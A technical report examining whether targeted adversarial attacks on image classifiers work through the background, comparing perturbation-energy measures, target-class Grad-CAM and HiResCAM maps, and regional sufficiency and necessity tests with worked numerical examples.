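# Testing whether targeted adversarial attacks on image classifiers rely on the background: evidence from Grad-CAM and feature selection

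## What it means for a targeted attack to rely on the background

An adversarial attack on an image classifier deliberately changes an image, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier outputs a wrong class. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses that class beforehand. If the photograph shows a dog on grass and the chosen class is "airliner", the attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs "airliner". Some researchers argue that such attacks work more through the background (the grass) than through the object (the dog). They base this on heatmaps of the regions that contribute to a classifier's output, and on methods that select the most influential pixels. But "the attack relies on the background" can mean at least four different things, and a single attacked image can support one of them while contradicting another.

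### The classifier and the attack

A classifier receives an image as a grid of numbers, with three per pixel for red, green and blue, or about 150,000 for a picture 224 pixels on a side. From these numbers, a neural network computes one raw score per class, called the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities. Softmax keeps the order of the scores, so the class with the highest logit is the prediction. An attacker who wants a photo of a dog classified as "airliner" can therefore raise the airliner logit, lower the dog logit, or do both.

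The attacker's main instrument is the gradient. For each number in the image, the gradient gives the rate at which some output of the network changes when that number changes a little. The output in question may be a logit, or it may be a loss, a single number for how far the network is from the result the attacker wants. The simplest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write its targeted form as

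x′ = x − ε · sign(∇L(x))

where x is the clean image, x′ the attacked image, L the loss for the target class and ε the step size. Every number in the picture moves by the same amount ε, up or down, whichever direction lowers the loss. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review of more than a hundred attacks, allow 300 steps for a targeted attack and 10 for an untargeted one.

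The difference between the attacked and the clean image is the perturbation. Attackers usually keep its size within a budget, of which two kinds matter here:

- An L-infinity budget caps the largest change to any single number. A common cap is 16/255, or 16 steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale.
- An L2 budget caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can spend it on large changes in a few places or small changes in many.

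Neither perturbation budget distinguishes the object from the background. *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes that essentially all earlier attacks on image classifiers had treated the whole image alike. So if a perturbation is stronger in one region, the cause is normally the gradient, not a rule the attacker imposed.

The US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes targeted attacks, in which the attacker selects the wrong class, from untargeted attacks, in which any wrong class will do. An untargeted attack on a picture of a dog can succeed by weakening the evidence for "dog" until "wolf" scores higher, and that evidence presumably sits largely on the dog. A targeted attack may have to raise the score for "airliner" above that of every other class, although the picture contains no aircraft. The new evidence need not appear where the old evidence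 was, so findings about untargeted attacks may not apply to targeted ones.

Attackers who lack access to the model they want to fool, the victim model, can compute the attack on a surrogate model and try the result on the victim. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines a targeted attack as transferring when the surrogate classifies the clean image correctly and both models assign the attacked image to the target class. A claim that an attack relies on the background must specify which model it is about, because in a photo of a dog on grass, the surrogate may respond mostly to the changes in the grass while the victim responds mostly to the changes on the dog.

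The glossary in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) defines the "target model" as the model under attack and the "target image" as the clean image that the attacker alters, so neither term refers to the target class. It is safer to use "target" only for the class that the attacker chose, and to call the other two the "victim model" and the "clean image".

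### Drawing the line between object and background

An object mask records whether each pixel belongs to the labelled object. The foreground is everything inside the mask and the background is everything else. Some papers define the two differently, and the definition can change a result. *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples* defines the foreground by visual salience, as the regions that catch a viewer's attention, so a bright red ball on the grass could count as foreground even if the label is "dog". *Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification* (2019) attacks every pixel outside a rectangular box around the object, and notes that the boxes are imperfect, so some of the attacked pixels are not background. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) uses separate masks for the subject, a "carrier" region and the rest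 of the image.

The measurement also has to account for area, because backgrounds are often large. If the dog fills 30 per cent of the picture, a perturbation spread evenly over the image has 70 per cent of its total in the background. Dividing the perturbation's background share by the background's fraction of the area corrects for this. The result is called the background enrichment, and a value of 1 means that the perturbation is, on average, as dense in the background as on the dog.

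An attribution map is a heatmap of how much each image location contributes to a class score. Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), the best-known method for making one, weights the feature maps of a late network layer by the average gradient of the class score. Each map is specific to one class, so for a photograph of a cat and a dog, the "cat" map and the "dog" map highlight different animals. An attacked image has one map for the original class and another for the attacker's target class, and *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* (2019) notes that the two can mark different regions. Only the target-class map is relevant to where the evidence for a target such as "airliner" lies.

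### Four claims and the tools for testing them

| Claim | Statement | How researchers test it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Placement | Most of the perturbation lies in the background. | Measure the perturbation's energy (the sum of squared changes) inside and outside the mask |
| 2. Evidence | The evidence for the target class lies in the background. | Compute a Grad-CAM map for the target class |
| 3. Sufficiency | Perturbing the background alone produces the target class. | Attack the background only and leave the object clean |
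| 4. Necessity | The attack fails once the clean background is back. | Paste the clean background into the attacked image |

Placement is the easiest claim to check because it requires only the two images and a mask, not access to the classifier. It is also the weakest claim, because checking it doesn't show how the classifier responds to the change.

The evidence claim does take the classifier into account, but it is somewhat ambiguous. A Grad-CAM map for "airliner" shows where features raise the airliner logit, so it leaves out any part of the attack that works by lowering the dog logit. It can also include evidence that was there before the attack, such as a strip of sky, so a map of the attacked image is hard to interpret without the same map for the clean one. And a single cell in a late layer draws on a wide patch of pixels, so heat over the grass can come from changes to the dog beside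 it. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* instead divides the length of the classifier's gradient among its three regions. This measures how strongly the loss would respond to a further small change in each region, not how much the changes already made have contributed.

Kelly and Chockler (2025) define sufficiency and necessity exactly in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*. A set of pixels is sufficient if the classifier still outputs the same class when some masking value replaces every other pixel, and necessary if masking only that set changes the class. The masking values may come from another image, so the definitions can be applied to an attack by treating the attacked image as the one to explain and taking the masking values from the clean image. The background is then sufficient if the classifier still outputs "airliner" after the dog's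 clean pixels are restored, and necessary if restoring the grass's clean pixels instead changes the class. Kelly and Chockler also require the set to be minimal. Regional tests drop that requirement because the experimenter fixes the region in advance, so a "sufficient" background may include large stretches of grass that contribute nothing.

The tests for necessity and sufficiency overlap. Pasting clean grass into the attacked image produces an attacked dog on clean grass, which is the same image used to test whether the dog's perturbation is sufficient. With one fixed perturbation and two regions, there are only two mixed images to test, and "the background is necessary" is equivalent to "the changes on the dog are not enough". If the experimenter instead computes a new attack confined to the grass, with the full perturbation budget and as many steps as needed, success shows that changing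 only the grass can make this classifier predict the target class. It does not show whether the original attack, which could change the whole image, relied on the grass.

Feature selection means choosing a small set of pixels, regions or internal features that accounts for a prediction. Which claim it tests depends on how it selects them. A method that ranks pixels by attribution score and keeps the highest tests the evidence claim. One that removes pixels from the attack until the classifier no longer predicts "airliner" tests necessity. The two can be combined. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) rescales attribution scores to between 0 and 1, applies a series of thresholds to get sets of pixels, and checks each set for sufficiency and necessity, since a high score guarantees neither.

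### One dog, three attacks

Suppose the dog fills 30 per cent of the picture. On the clean image, the dog logit is 12 and the airliner logit is 2, so "airliner" trails by 10. For simplicity, assume that no other class matters and that the effects of perturbing the dog and the background add up. The classifier picks "airliner" whenever the airliner logit is higher than the dog logit.

| Imagined attack | Perturbation energy in the grass | Push from the grass | Push from the dog | Airliner's lead, whole attack | Lead with clean grass | Lead with clean dog |
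|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 70% | 2 | 12 | +4 | +2 | −8 |
| Mostly on the dog | 20% | 4 | 8 | +2 | −2 | −6 |
| Doubled up | 70% | 11 | 11 | +12 | +1 | +1 |

With the even spread, placement holds because most of the perturbation lies in the grass, but necessity fails because the classifier still outputs "airliner" after the clean grass is restored. Goodfellow and colleagues' account of linear models shows how this can happen. In a linear model, the score changes by the sum, over all pixels, of each pixel's weight times its change. The gradient sign step changes every pixel by the same magnitude, so the perturbation energy in a region depends only on its area, while the region's effect on the score also depends on its weights. If the weights on the dog are on average 14 times as large as those on the grass, the dog supplies 12 of the 14 points from 30 per cent of the area.

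The attack that falls mostly on the dog reverses the pattern. Only a fifth of its energy lies in the grass, so placement fails, but restoring the grass stops the classifier from predicting "airliner", so necessity holds. Restoring the dog also breaks the attack, and by a wider margin, so the result for the grass alone does not establish that the attack works through the background. The test therefore needs to run on both regions. It also needs an area-matched control, the same test on a random region of equal size, because restoring 70 per cent of an attacked image may well be enough to undo the attack, wherever that 70 per cent lies.

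In the doubled-up attack, the perturbation in either the background or the dog is sufficient on its own to make the classifier output the target class, so neither region's perturbation is necessary.

In real networks, the effects of different regions do not simply add up. Kelly and Chockler show a photograph that a standard network classifies as a ladybug. Keeping a small subset of its pixels and masking the rest still gives "ladybug", but restoring at most 20 more pixels changes the classification to "eft", a young newt. Perturbing two regions together can therefore have a larger or smaller effect than their separate effects would suggest, and the only way to find out is to run the classifier on the mixed images.

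### The attack's reliance and the classifier's reliance

All four claims concern an attack, meaning a particular perturbation of a particular image, tried on a particular model. Whether the classifier uses backgrounds on clean images is a separate question. Suppose a network was trained on images that mostly show airliners against sky, and it learned to use blue expanses as evidence for "airliner". That reliance is a property of the classifier, and one would test for it by moving clean objects onto new backgrounds.

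The habit may make a background attack easier, but neither kind of reliance implies the other. An attacker could fool the sky-dependent network by changing only the dog's fur. A network that ignores ordinary grass and sky might still respond to a perturbation placed there, since the pattern need not resemble anything in a natural background. Classifiers' reliance on the background is therefore at most a possible explanation for background attacks, and evidence of it does not show that a particular attack relies on the background.

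To test the claims, this report first covers how to measure where the perturbation falls. It then covers target-class Grad-CAM maps, what studies of attacked images have found with them, and how to select the pixels and features that make the attack work. Later sections cover checks on whether the attributions can be trusted, experiments that attack or restore a single region, and the role of the classifier's own use of backgrounds. The report ends with the conclusions that the evidence supports.

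## Measuring where the perturbation falls

Subtracting the clean image from the attacked one gives the perturbation exactly, so most of the error in measuring where it falls comes from the object mask.

### Obtaining a mask

The easiest mask to make is a rectangular bounding box, but an oval object fills only about 79 per cent of the tightest box around it, and the rest is background. A segmentation mask follows the object's outline. The ImageNet-S dataset provides segmentation masks for photographs from ImageNet, the standard image collection for testing classifiers, and *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) used them to move objects onto new backgrounds. Where no masks exist, a segmentation network can produce them. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* used the SAM3 model for this. Segmentation networks often miss thin parts such as a tail, and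 a yes-or-no mask cannot correctly label a pixel that mixes fur and grass.

A salient-object detector marks whatever stands out in the picture, without using the label. Its output usually fades from 1 to 0 across the object's edge, so the outline depends on the cut-off the researcher picks. Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, point out that saliency maps trained on human eye fixations do not always capture the labelled class. They use class activation maps, a forerunner of Grad-CAM, but note that these lack pixel-level precision. These maps are also questionable as masks for this purpose because they mark what the classifier responds to, which may include part of the background.

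Small errors in an object's outline can noticeably change its measured area. If a square object is 120 pixels wide in a picture 224 pixels wide, moving its outline inwards by 4 pixels shrinks it to 25 per cent of the picture, and moving it outwards by 4 pixels enlarges it to 33 per cent. *Query-Only Prompt-Agnostic Attacks on Visual In-Context Learning* (2026), which is about a different task from classification, dilates a foreground mask to include the boundary and erodes it to get an interior less affected by mixed colours. The same operations can check the measurement here. If the perturbation favours the background under the eroded mask and the object under the dilated one, the result depends on the edge.

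### Background share and enrichment

Write δᵢ for the change to number i in the image. Then

background share = (sum of δᵢ² over the background) / (sum of δᵢ² over the whole image)

and dividing this by the background's fraction of the area gives the enrichment.

Suppose a picture shows a dog on grass, and the grass background covers 75 per cent of the area and holds 60 per cent of the perturbation's energy. The background's enrichment is 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.8, so it holds less energy than expected from its area. The dog has the other 40 per cent of the energy on 25 per cent of the area, an enrichment of 1.6. Saying that most of the perturbation lies in the background would be true but quite misleading, because the perturbation is twice as dense on the dog as on the grass.

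The maximum enrichment depends on how much of the picture is background. If all of the energy lay in the background, the enrichment would be 1.33 in this example, but 2 in a picture that is half background. An average over many images is therefore hard to interpret without their background areas.

Whether a study squares the changes also affects its score. *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* divides the length of the perturbation inside the top 30 per cent of a class activation map (the square root of its energy there) by its total length. An even perturbation would score √0.3, or about 0.55, and a reader who mistook that for a share of energy would wrongly conclude that the perturbation favours the region.

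### The attack's distance measure fixes part of the answer

The fast gradient sign method spreads its energy evenly, so the enrichment is near 1 for any classifier, target class or image. For such an attack, a value near 1 doesn't show what the classifier responds to. A value further from 1 can also be an artefact. For example, pixel values in an overexposed white sky are already at their maximum of 255, so only downward changes are possible and the sky's enrichment drops below 1.

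An L2 budget gives a more informative result. In a linear model, the airliner's lead over the dog changes by the sum of wᵢδᵢ, where δᵢ is the change to number i and wᵢ is that number's weight. The most effective perturbation of a given L2 size makes each δᵢ proportional to wᵢ. Each number's energy, δᵢ², and its contribution to the lead, wᵢδᵢ, are then both proportional to wᵢ², so the background's share of the energy equals its share of the effect.

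Suppose the grass covers 75 per cent of the image and the weights on the dog are three times as large as those on the grass. With the same classifier and image, the L2 attack puts 25 per cent of its energy in the grass, an enrichment of 0.33. The sign attack puts 75 per cent there, an enrichment of 1, although the grass contributes only half of that attack's effect. In a real network the gradient changes as the image changes, so energy matches effect only approximately under L2.

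The targeted attacks in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* show the same influence. Of four attacks on ImageNet pictures, the iterated sign attack had the smallest share of its perturbation inside the class activation region, because the sign operation perturbs every pixel. An attack that penalises the number of pixel groups it changes had the largest share.

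Attackers can choose between several such penalties. *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm* (Zhu, Chen and Wang, 2021) gives one version of its attack that counts the individual numbers changed, which allows scattered changes, and another that counts the groups changed, which favours filling a few compact regions. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) groups adjacent pixels and describes the resulting regions as critical from the network's perspective.

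Other design choices affect the location for reasons unrelated to the classifier:

- *GreedyFool* (2020) scores the visibility of a change by the local texture, since people notice noise less in textured areas than in smooth ones. An attack with this penalty has a reason to prefer grass to clear sky.
- The Boundary Attack starts from an image of the target class and moves towards the clean image. As *Guessing Smart* (2018) notes, the two may already be similar in some regions and very different in others, so the remaining perturbation can depend on which airliner photograph the attacker started from.
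- *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples* allows only small changes in the foreground and larger ones in the background. A high background share in such an attack reflects the attacker's rule.

Energy can shift between regions even when the total is fixed. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* adds a secondary object (the carrier) to the background and rescales the whole gradient to a set size at each step. If the gradient has length 3 on the subject and 4 on the rest of the image, the subject gets 9/25, or 36 per cent, of the update's energy. If a carrier then adds a component of length 12, the subject's share falls to 9/169, or about 5 per cent, even though the classifier is as sensitive to the subject as before.

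### A perceptual distance compared with L2

Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2021), in *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training*, tested how much the choice of distance measure matters by comparing two untargeted attacks. Both raise the classifier's loss while penalizing the size of the perturbation. One uses the perturbation's L2 length as the penalty, and the other uses LPIPS, which runs the clean and attacked images through a pretrained network and measures the distance between the outputs of its internal layers. Azizmalayeri and Rohban argue that those layers respond mainly to the object, so background changes add little to the LPIPS penalty and the attack shifts toward the background.

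They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Segmentation networks estimated, for each pixel, the probability pᵢ that it belongs to the object. The architecture for CIFAR-10 came from Lehman (2019) and the one for ImageNet-100 from Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2017). The foreground-to-background ratio is then

F2B = [Σ|δᵢ|pᵢ / Σpᵢ] / [Σ|δᵢ|(1 − pᵢ) / Σ(1 − pᵢ)]

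This ratio is the average absolute change on the object divided by the average absolute change in the background. It therefore corrects for area, and a value of 1 means no preference. The last column below converts the ratio to a background enrichment, assuming the background covers 75 per cent of the picture. The enrichment here uses absolute changes, not squared ones.

| Images | Penalty | F2B (Azizmalayeri and Rohban) | Background enrichment at 75% background |
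|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 1.69 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | LPIPS | 1.42 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet-100 | L2 | 1.16 | 0.96 |
| ImageNet-100 | LPIPS | 1.06 | 0.99 |

All four ratios are above 1, so on average even the LPIPS perturbation is denser on the object than on the background. Azizmalayeri and Rohban describe the LPIPS attack as biased towards the background, which is true only relative to the L2 attack. The soft masks may partly explain why the ImageNet-100 ratios are close to 1. A pixel with a probability of 0.5 counts half towards each region, and a network that gave every pixel 0.5 would produce a ratio of exactly 1 for any attack. Averaging ratios can also give a value above 1 when there is no overall preference for the object. For example, ratios of 2 and 0.5 are equally strong in opposite directions, but their average is 1.25.

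### Average maps for seven attacks

Prakash and colleagues averaged the location of the perturbation over many images for each of seven attack settings, including the fast gradient sign method at two strengths, its iterated form, and the Carlini-Wagner attack. They visually compared these maps with a map of where the most salient object usually is. They conclude that most attacks search the whole image regardless of where the object is, especially attacks whose distance measure hardly limits the number of changed pixels.

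The maps are images without numbers, so they don't give the share of the perturbation that falls on the background. The sign attacks would produce an even spread anyway. Averaging also hides where the perturbation falls in single images, since an average that peaks in the centre could come from an attack that concentrates on the object in each image or from one that favours the centre wherever the object is. The paper's defence results cover only untargeted attacks, because Prakash and colleagues considered targeted attacks harder to generate and easier to defend against.

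The paper's defence provides a small indirect test of where the perturbation falls. It replaces some pixels with nearby ones, choosing them either at random or mostly away from the object. Compared with random choice, choosing pixels mostly away from the object raised the proportion of attacked images that regained their correct class from 0.880 to 0.912 for the iterated sign attack and from 0.931 to 0.952 for Carlini-Wagner, but lowered it from 0.914 to 0.911 for DeepFool. The gains are small, and they may come as much from leaving the object intact as from removing noise in the background.

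### Small and weakly textured objects

Some pictures are easier to attack than others, and the amount of background seems to matter. Liang, Liu and Pun (2026), in *OTI*, propose a measure called object texture intensity:

OTI(x) = (1 / CHW) · ‖object(x) ⊙ (f ∗ x)‖₁

Here f is the Sobel operator, a standard edge filter that gives large values where brightness changes sharply. The mask object(x) is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies the two pixel by pixel, which removes the background. The score is the sum of the absolute values divided by the number of channels, rows and columns (C, H and W). It is low if the object is small or weakly textured. For ImageNet, the mask comes from a salient-object detector called VST, on the grounds that the salient and the labelled object largely coincide there.

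Liang and colleagues ranked the 50,000 ImageNet validation images by this score and attacked the lowest-scoring tenth. They computed untargeted attacks on a surrogate and tried them on other models, where the attacks succeeded 13.39 percentage points more often than on randomly chosen images. For targeted attacks, with a ResNet-50 surrogate and an L-infinity budget of 16/255, the gain was 6.79 points. They report success rates for different slices of the ranking, not correlation coefficients. In untargeted tests, the object's area alone generally predicted success better than the texture of the whole image, and the combined score did better than either.

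Liang and colleagues attribute this result to the classifier having less evidence when the object is small or blurry, so the image starts closer to the decision boundary, the point at which the predicted class changes. In the dog example, the dog logit might start at 7 instead of 12, and a weaker push anywhere in the picture would be enough. A small object also leaves a larger background, so the result could be taken as a sign that attacks work through the background, but the score uses only the clean image and does not measure where the perturbation falls. Some of the untargeted gain may not be due to the attack. The formula Liang and colleagues use counts every image whose final prediction differs from the true label as a success, including images the victim model already got wrong, unless they removed those first.

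### Why the location of energy is weak evidence

A small part of a perturbation can change the classifier's output while a much larger part has no effect. Suppose an attack on the dog photograph, where "airliner" trails by 10, changes 1,000 numbers in the grass by 8 each, and each number has a weight of 0.01 in the airliner's lead. If half of these changes raise the lead and half lower it, they cancel out. The attack also changes 60 numbers on the dog by 2 each, each with a weight of 0.1, and all of these changes raise the lead. That adds 12, so the classifier outputs "airliner", even though 99.6 per cent of the perturbation's energy is in the grass.

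In real attacks, the effect of the perturbation in a region is not proportional to its size, and the extent of the mismatch depends on the attack method. For 5,000 attacked ImageNet images, *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* compared the size of the perturbation in each small grid cell with the change in the true-class and target-class logits when that cell's perturbation was removed. Size and logit change were more strongly correlated for attacks that minimise an L1 or L2 penalty than for the iterated sign attack. The size of the perturbation in a region is therefore a particularly poor guide to its effect in a sign attack.

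Attacks also do not necessarily put their energy where it would be most effective. In *Don't Waste the Noise*, Shirian and Vadaei (2026) ran three standard untargeted attacks on models trained to resist attack, with a shared budget for the total absolute change and a cap at each location. They ranked locations by the gradient of the true class on the clean image and found that the attacks put only 10.6 to 11.3 per cent of the total change in the top tenth, where an even spread would put 10 per cent. Adding a reward for changes in those locations raised one attack's success rate on ImageNet from 24.0 to 36.8 per cent. But a reward for randomly shuffled locations also raised it, to 29.2 per cent, and on CIFAR-10 too strong a reward lowered success again. Equal energy in two regions may also have unequal effects. *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space* (2021)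 found the foreground far more vulnerable to perturbation than the background.

In *Spatially Correlated Patterns in Adversarial Images*, Chattopadhyay, Yip and colleagues (2020) found the pixels that a sign attack had changed most and that seemed unimportant for classification. They blanked that region in the clean images and attacked again. Their datasets had two classes, so any wrong class was automatically the target. The classifier's accuracy under attack rose from 5.85 to 46.11 per cent on microscope images of malaria-infected cells, but it barely changed on photographs of cats (3.47 to 3.49 per cent) and fell on photographs of dogs (7.37 to 2.67 per cent). Blanking the supposedly unimportant region also cut accuracy on unattacked cat photographs from 98.97 to 85.35 per cent.

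## Computing a Grad-CAM map for the target class

The location of a perturbation's energy is weak evidence because it doesn't show how the classifier responds. A target-class Grad-CAM map starts from that response, the "airliner" logit in the running example, and traces it back to locations in the image. But computing the map involves several choices, and some can shift heat from the dog to the grass even when the attack stays the same.

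### From the logit to a heatmap

Selvaraju and colleagues designed Grad-CAM for convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides small filters over its input. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers (activations) that are high where the filter's pattern occurs. To make a target-class map of an attacked image, a researcher takes these steps:

1. Run the attacked image through the network, and store the airliner logit y and the feature maps A₁, A₂, … of a late convolutional layer.
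2. Compute the gradient of y with respect to every activation. Each feature map now has a matching grid of gradients.
3. Average each gradient grid over its Z cells. This gives one weight per feature map, αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j).
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add up the results, M(i, j) = Σₖ αₖAₖ(i, j).
5. Apply the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero.
6. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image, usually by bilinear interpolation, which fills the space between cell centres with weighted averages of the nearest cells.
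7. Rescale the values to between 0 and 1 and lay them over the picture as colours.

The background share of heat is then

background share = (sum of the heat over the background) / (sum of the heat over the whole map)

and dividing it by the background's fraction of the area gives the enrichment, as with perturbation energy.

Dividing a map by its maximum leaves the share unchanged but discards the map's strength. The brightest cell gets the value 1 whether it adds 10 points to the airliner logit or 0.01. A clean photograph may contain hardly any evidence for "airliner", but its map will still have a bright spot. Selvaraju and colleagues used the strength in one test, treating a class as absent if the maximum of its map fell below a threshold.

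### A bright cell that lowers the score

A layer might have a single 2 by 2 feature map, with the dog in the top-left cell and grass in the other three.

| Cell | Activation | Gradient | Grad-CAM (activation × average gradient) | Activation × own gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left (dog) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| Top right (grass) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bottom left (grass) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bottom right (grass) | 4 | −1 | 2 | −4 |

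The average gradient, α, is (3 + 0 + 0 − 1) / 4 = 0.5. The Grad-CAM values add up to 5, and those in the grass add up to 3, so the background share is 60 per cent. The grass covers 75 per cent of the area, so the enrichment is 60 / 75 = 0.8.

If the airliner logit is the sum of these four activations weighted by their gradients, it equals 12 + 0 + 0 − 4 = 8. The bottom-right cell lowers the logit by 4, yet Grad-CAM colours it as brightly as the dog. The other two grass cells contribute nothing but together receive a fifth of the heat. A researcher who relied on the grass's 60 per cent share of the heat would conclude that the grass supplies most of the evidence for "airliner", even though its overall effect is to lower the logit.

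The error comes from averaging the gradients over each feature map to get a single weight. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, point out that this weight can only scale the whole map or flip its sign. Averaging therefore discards any differences in the gradients from cell to cell.

### HiResCAM

Draelos and Carin's alternative, HiResCAM, omits the averaging and multiplies each activation by its own gradient:

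H(i, j) = Σₖ Aₖ(i, j) · ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

In the example, this gives the last column of the table. After ReLU, only the dog's cell has any heat, so the background share is zero.

HiResCAM comes with a guarantee for networks in which a single fully connected layer (one that computes a weighted sum of all its inputs) follows the last convolutional layer. The logit is then

y = Σₖ Σᵢⱼ wₖ(i, j) · Aₖ(i, j) + b

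where b is a constant. The gradient with respect to an activation is simply its weight wₖ(i, j), so the HiResCAM values are the very terms that the network adds up to get the logit. A positive cell raises the logit by exactly its value. The guarantee does not extend to earlier layers or to networks that end in several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16, an older network common in Grad-CAM studies.

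Draelos and Carin compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with 20 kinds of object outlined. They used variants of two standard networks, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, each ending in one fully connected layer. Over the 1,449 validation images, the average L2 distance between the Grad-CAM map and the locations the network used ranged from 0.63 to 3.03, depending on the class and network. For HiResCAM, the distance was always 0, which follows from the proof because the HiResCAM map defines "the locations used". The Grad-CAM distances show that the averaging error occurs in trained networks, not only in constructed examples.

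For a claim about backgrounds, the direction of the error matters more than its size. Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers 250 pairs of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps from the ResNet variant and collected five answers to each of three questions. In 16 of the 20 classes, the workers more often said that Grad-CAM highlighted the larger area. For dogs, they chose Grad-CAM in 71 per cent of answers and HiResCAM in 14 per cent, while for potted plants they chose Grad-CAM in 22 per cent and HiResCAM in 68 per cent. In 18 classes, they also more often judged Grad-CAM more focused on the labelled object. Grad-CAM's maps overlapped the objects' true outlines slightly better, with average overlap scores of 31.8 against 29.1 on the ResNet variant and 29.4 against 28.9 on the DenseNet variant.

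So in these photographs Grad-CAM, if anything, shifted heat towards the object. In one of them, it suggested that the network had recognised a potted plant from the plant alone, while HiResCAM also marked other parts of the picture. In chest scans Grad-CAM did the opposite, highlighting the heart and body wall for findings in the lungs, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. The share of Grad-CAM heat on the background can therefore be too high or too low, so a researcher cannot apply a standard correction. None of these tests involved attacked images.

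Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2021) give a reason to keep the average in *CAMERAS*: a small change in an activation can greatly change its weight, and averaging dampens this noise. The concern seems particularly relevant to adversarial images, because attackers construct them by following gradients. But it does not apply where HiResCAM's guarantee holds, because with only one linear layer above the feature maps, the gradients are fixed weights that are the same for every image.

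### Heat where the network has no input

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested Grad-CAM on a network that could not use part of the image. They took a VGG-16 design whose last feature maps have 14 rows, and permanently zeroed all the weights connecting the bottom nine rows to the next layer. As a result, the lowest 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24 per cent of the image, had no effect on any class score. The network still classified 66.5 per cent of ImageNet validation images correctly, compared with 71.5 per cent without this restriction.

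The test images showed two animals of the same kind, with one of them in the blocked band at the bottom. Taimeskhanov and colleagues made 100 such images by joining photographs and another 100 with an image generator. Any heat in the band is an error. They measured it with

μ = (L2 length of the heat in the band) / (L2 length of the whole map)

Grad-CAM scored 0.227 on the joined photographs and 0.216 on the generated images, and HiResCAM scored 0 on both. An even map would score √0.24, or about 0.49, so Grad-CAM put less heat in the band than the band's area would predict, but still more than zero. HiResCAM's general guarantee does not cover this network because it has several fully connected layers, but the blocked cells have a gradient of exactly zero, so HiResCAM gives them no heat.

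As with perturbation energy, a ratio of L2 lengths is not a share of the total. In the 2 by 2 example, the grass has a 0.60 share of the heat, but the ratio of L2 lengths is √(4.5/8.5), or 0.73.

### Why the two methods agree on ResNet

Many newer networks, including ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet, end with global average pooling. They reduce each of the last feature maps to its average, and one linear layer turns those averages into logits:

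y = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j) + b

Each cell enters the average with the same factor 1/Z, so the gradient is

∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j) = wₖ/Z

in every cell. Averaging equal numbers changes nothing. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM both give

M(i, j) = (1/Z) Σₖ wₖAₖ(i, j)

and the sum of M over all cells is y − b. Selvaraju and colleagues and Draelos and Carin derive this agreement, up to a constant factor, from the older class activation map, which uses the weights wₖ directly. It is also why Draelos and Carin had to remove the pooling from their test networks, as the two methods would otherwise have produced identical maps.

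The four Grad-CAM values in the example could also come from a network with pooling, in which wₖ is 2 and the gradient is 0.5 in every cell. The logit would then be 5, and the grass would really contribute 60 per cent of it. Because the same heatmap can be correct for one network and misleading for another, a reader cannot tell from the heatmap alone whether it is correct.

Neither paper applies the formula to the difference between a clean and an attacked image, so what follows is a derivation from it and not one of their results. Let M be the airliner map of the clean image and M′ that of the attacked image, both before ReLU. The weights wₖ and the constant b belong to the network and stay the same, so subtracting one logit from the other gives

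y′ − y = Σᵢⱼ [M′(i, j) − M(i, j)]

The rise in the airliner logit is exactly the sum of one contribution per cell. The airliner's lead over the dog can be split the same way, using the airliner map minus the dog map. This second split also includes any drop in the dog logit caused by the attack.

The split requires the feature maps that go directly into the pooling. In a ResNet, these are the output of the final block, after its last addition and ReLU. The equality does not hold for the output of the last convolution inside that block. In VGG-16, the equality does not hold at any layer, and subtraction is harder to interpret because the weights αₖ also change between the clean and the attacked image.

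### Which class on which image

Grad-CAM software often maps the highest-scoring class by default, which is "dog" for the clean photograph and "airliner" for the attacked one. If the heat moves from the dog to the grass between these maps, the change in the class being mapped may be responsible, since an "airliner" map of the clean photograph might also have highlighted the grass. *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images* (2021) maps both the correct and the wrong class on both images, so a researcher can compare the two images for the same class.

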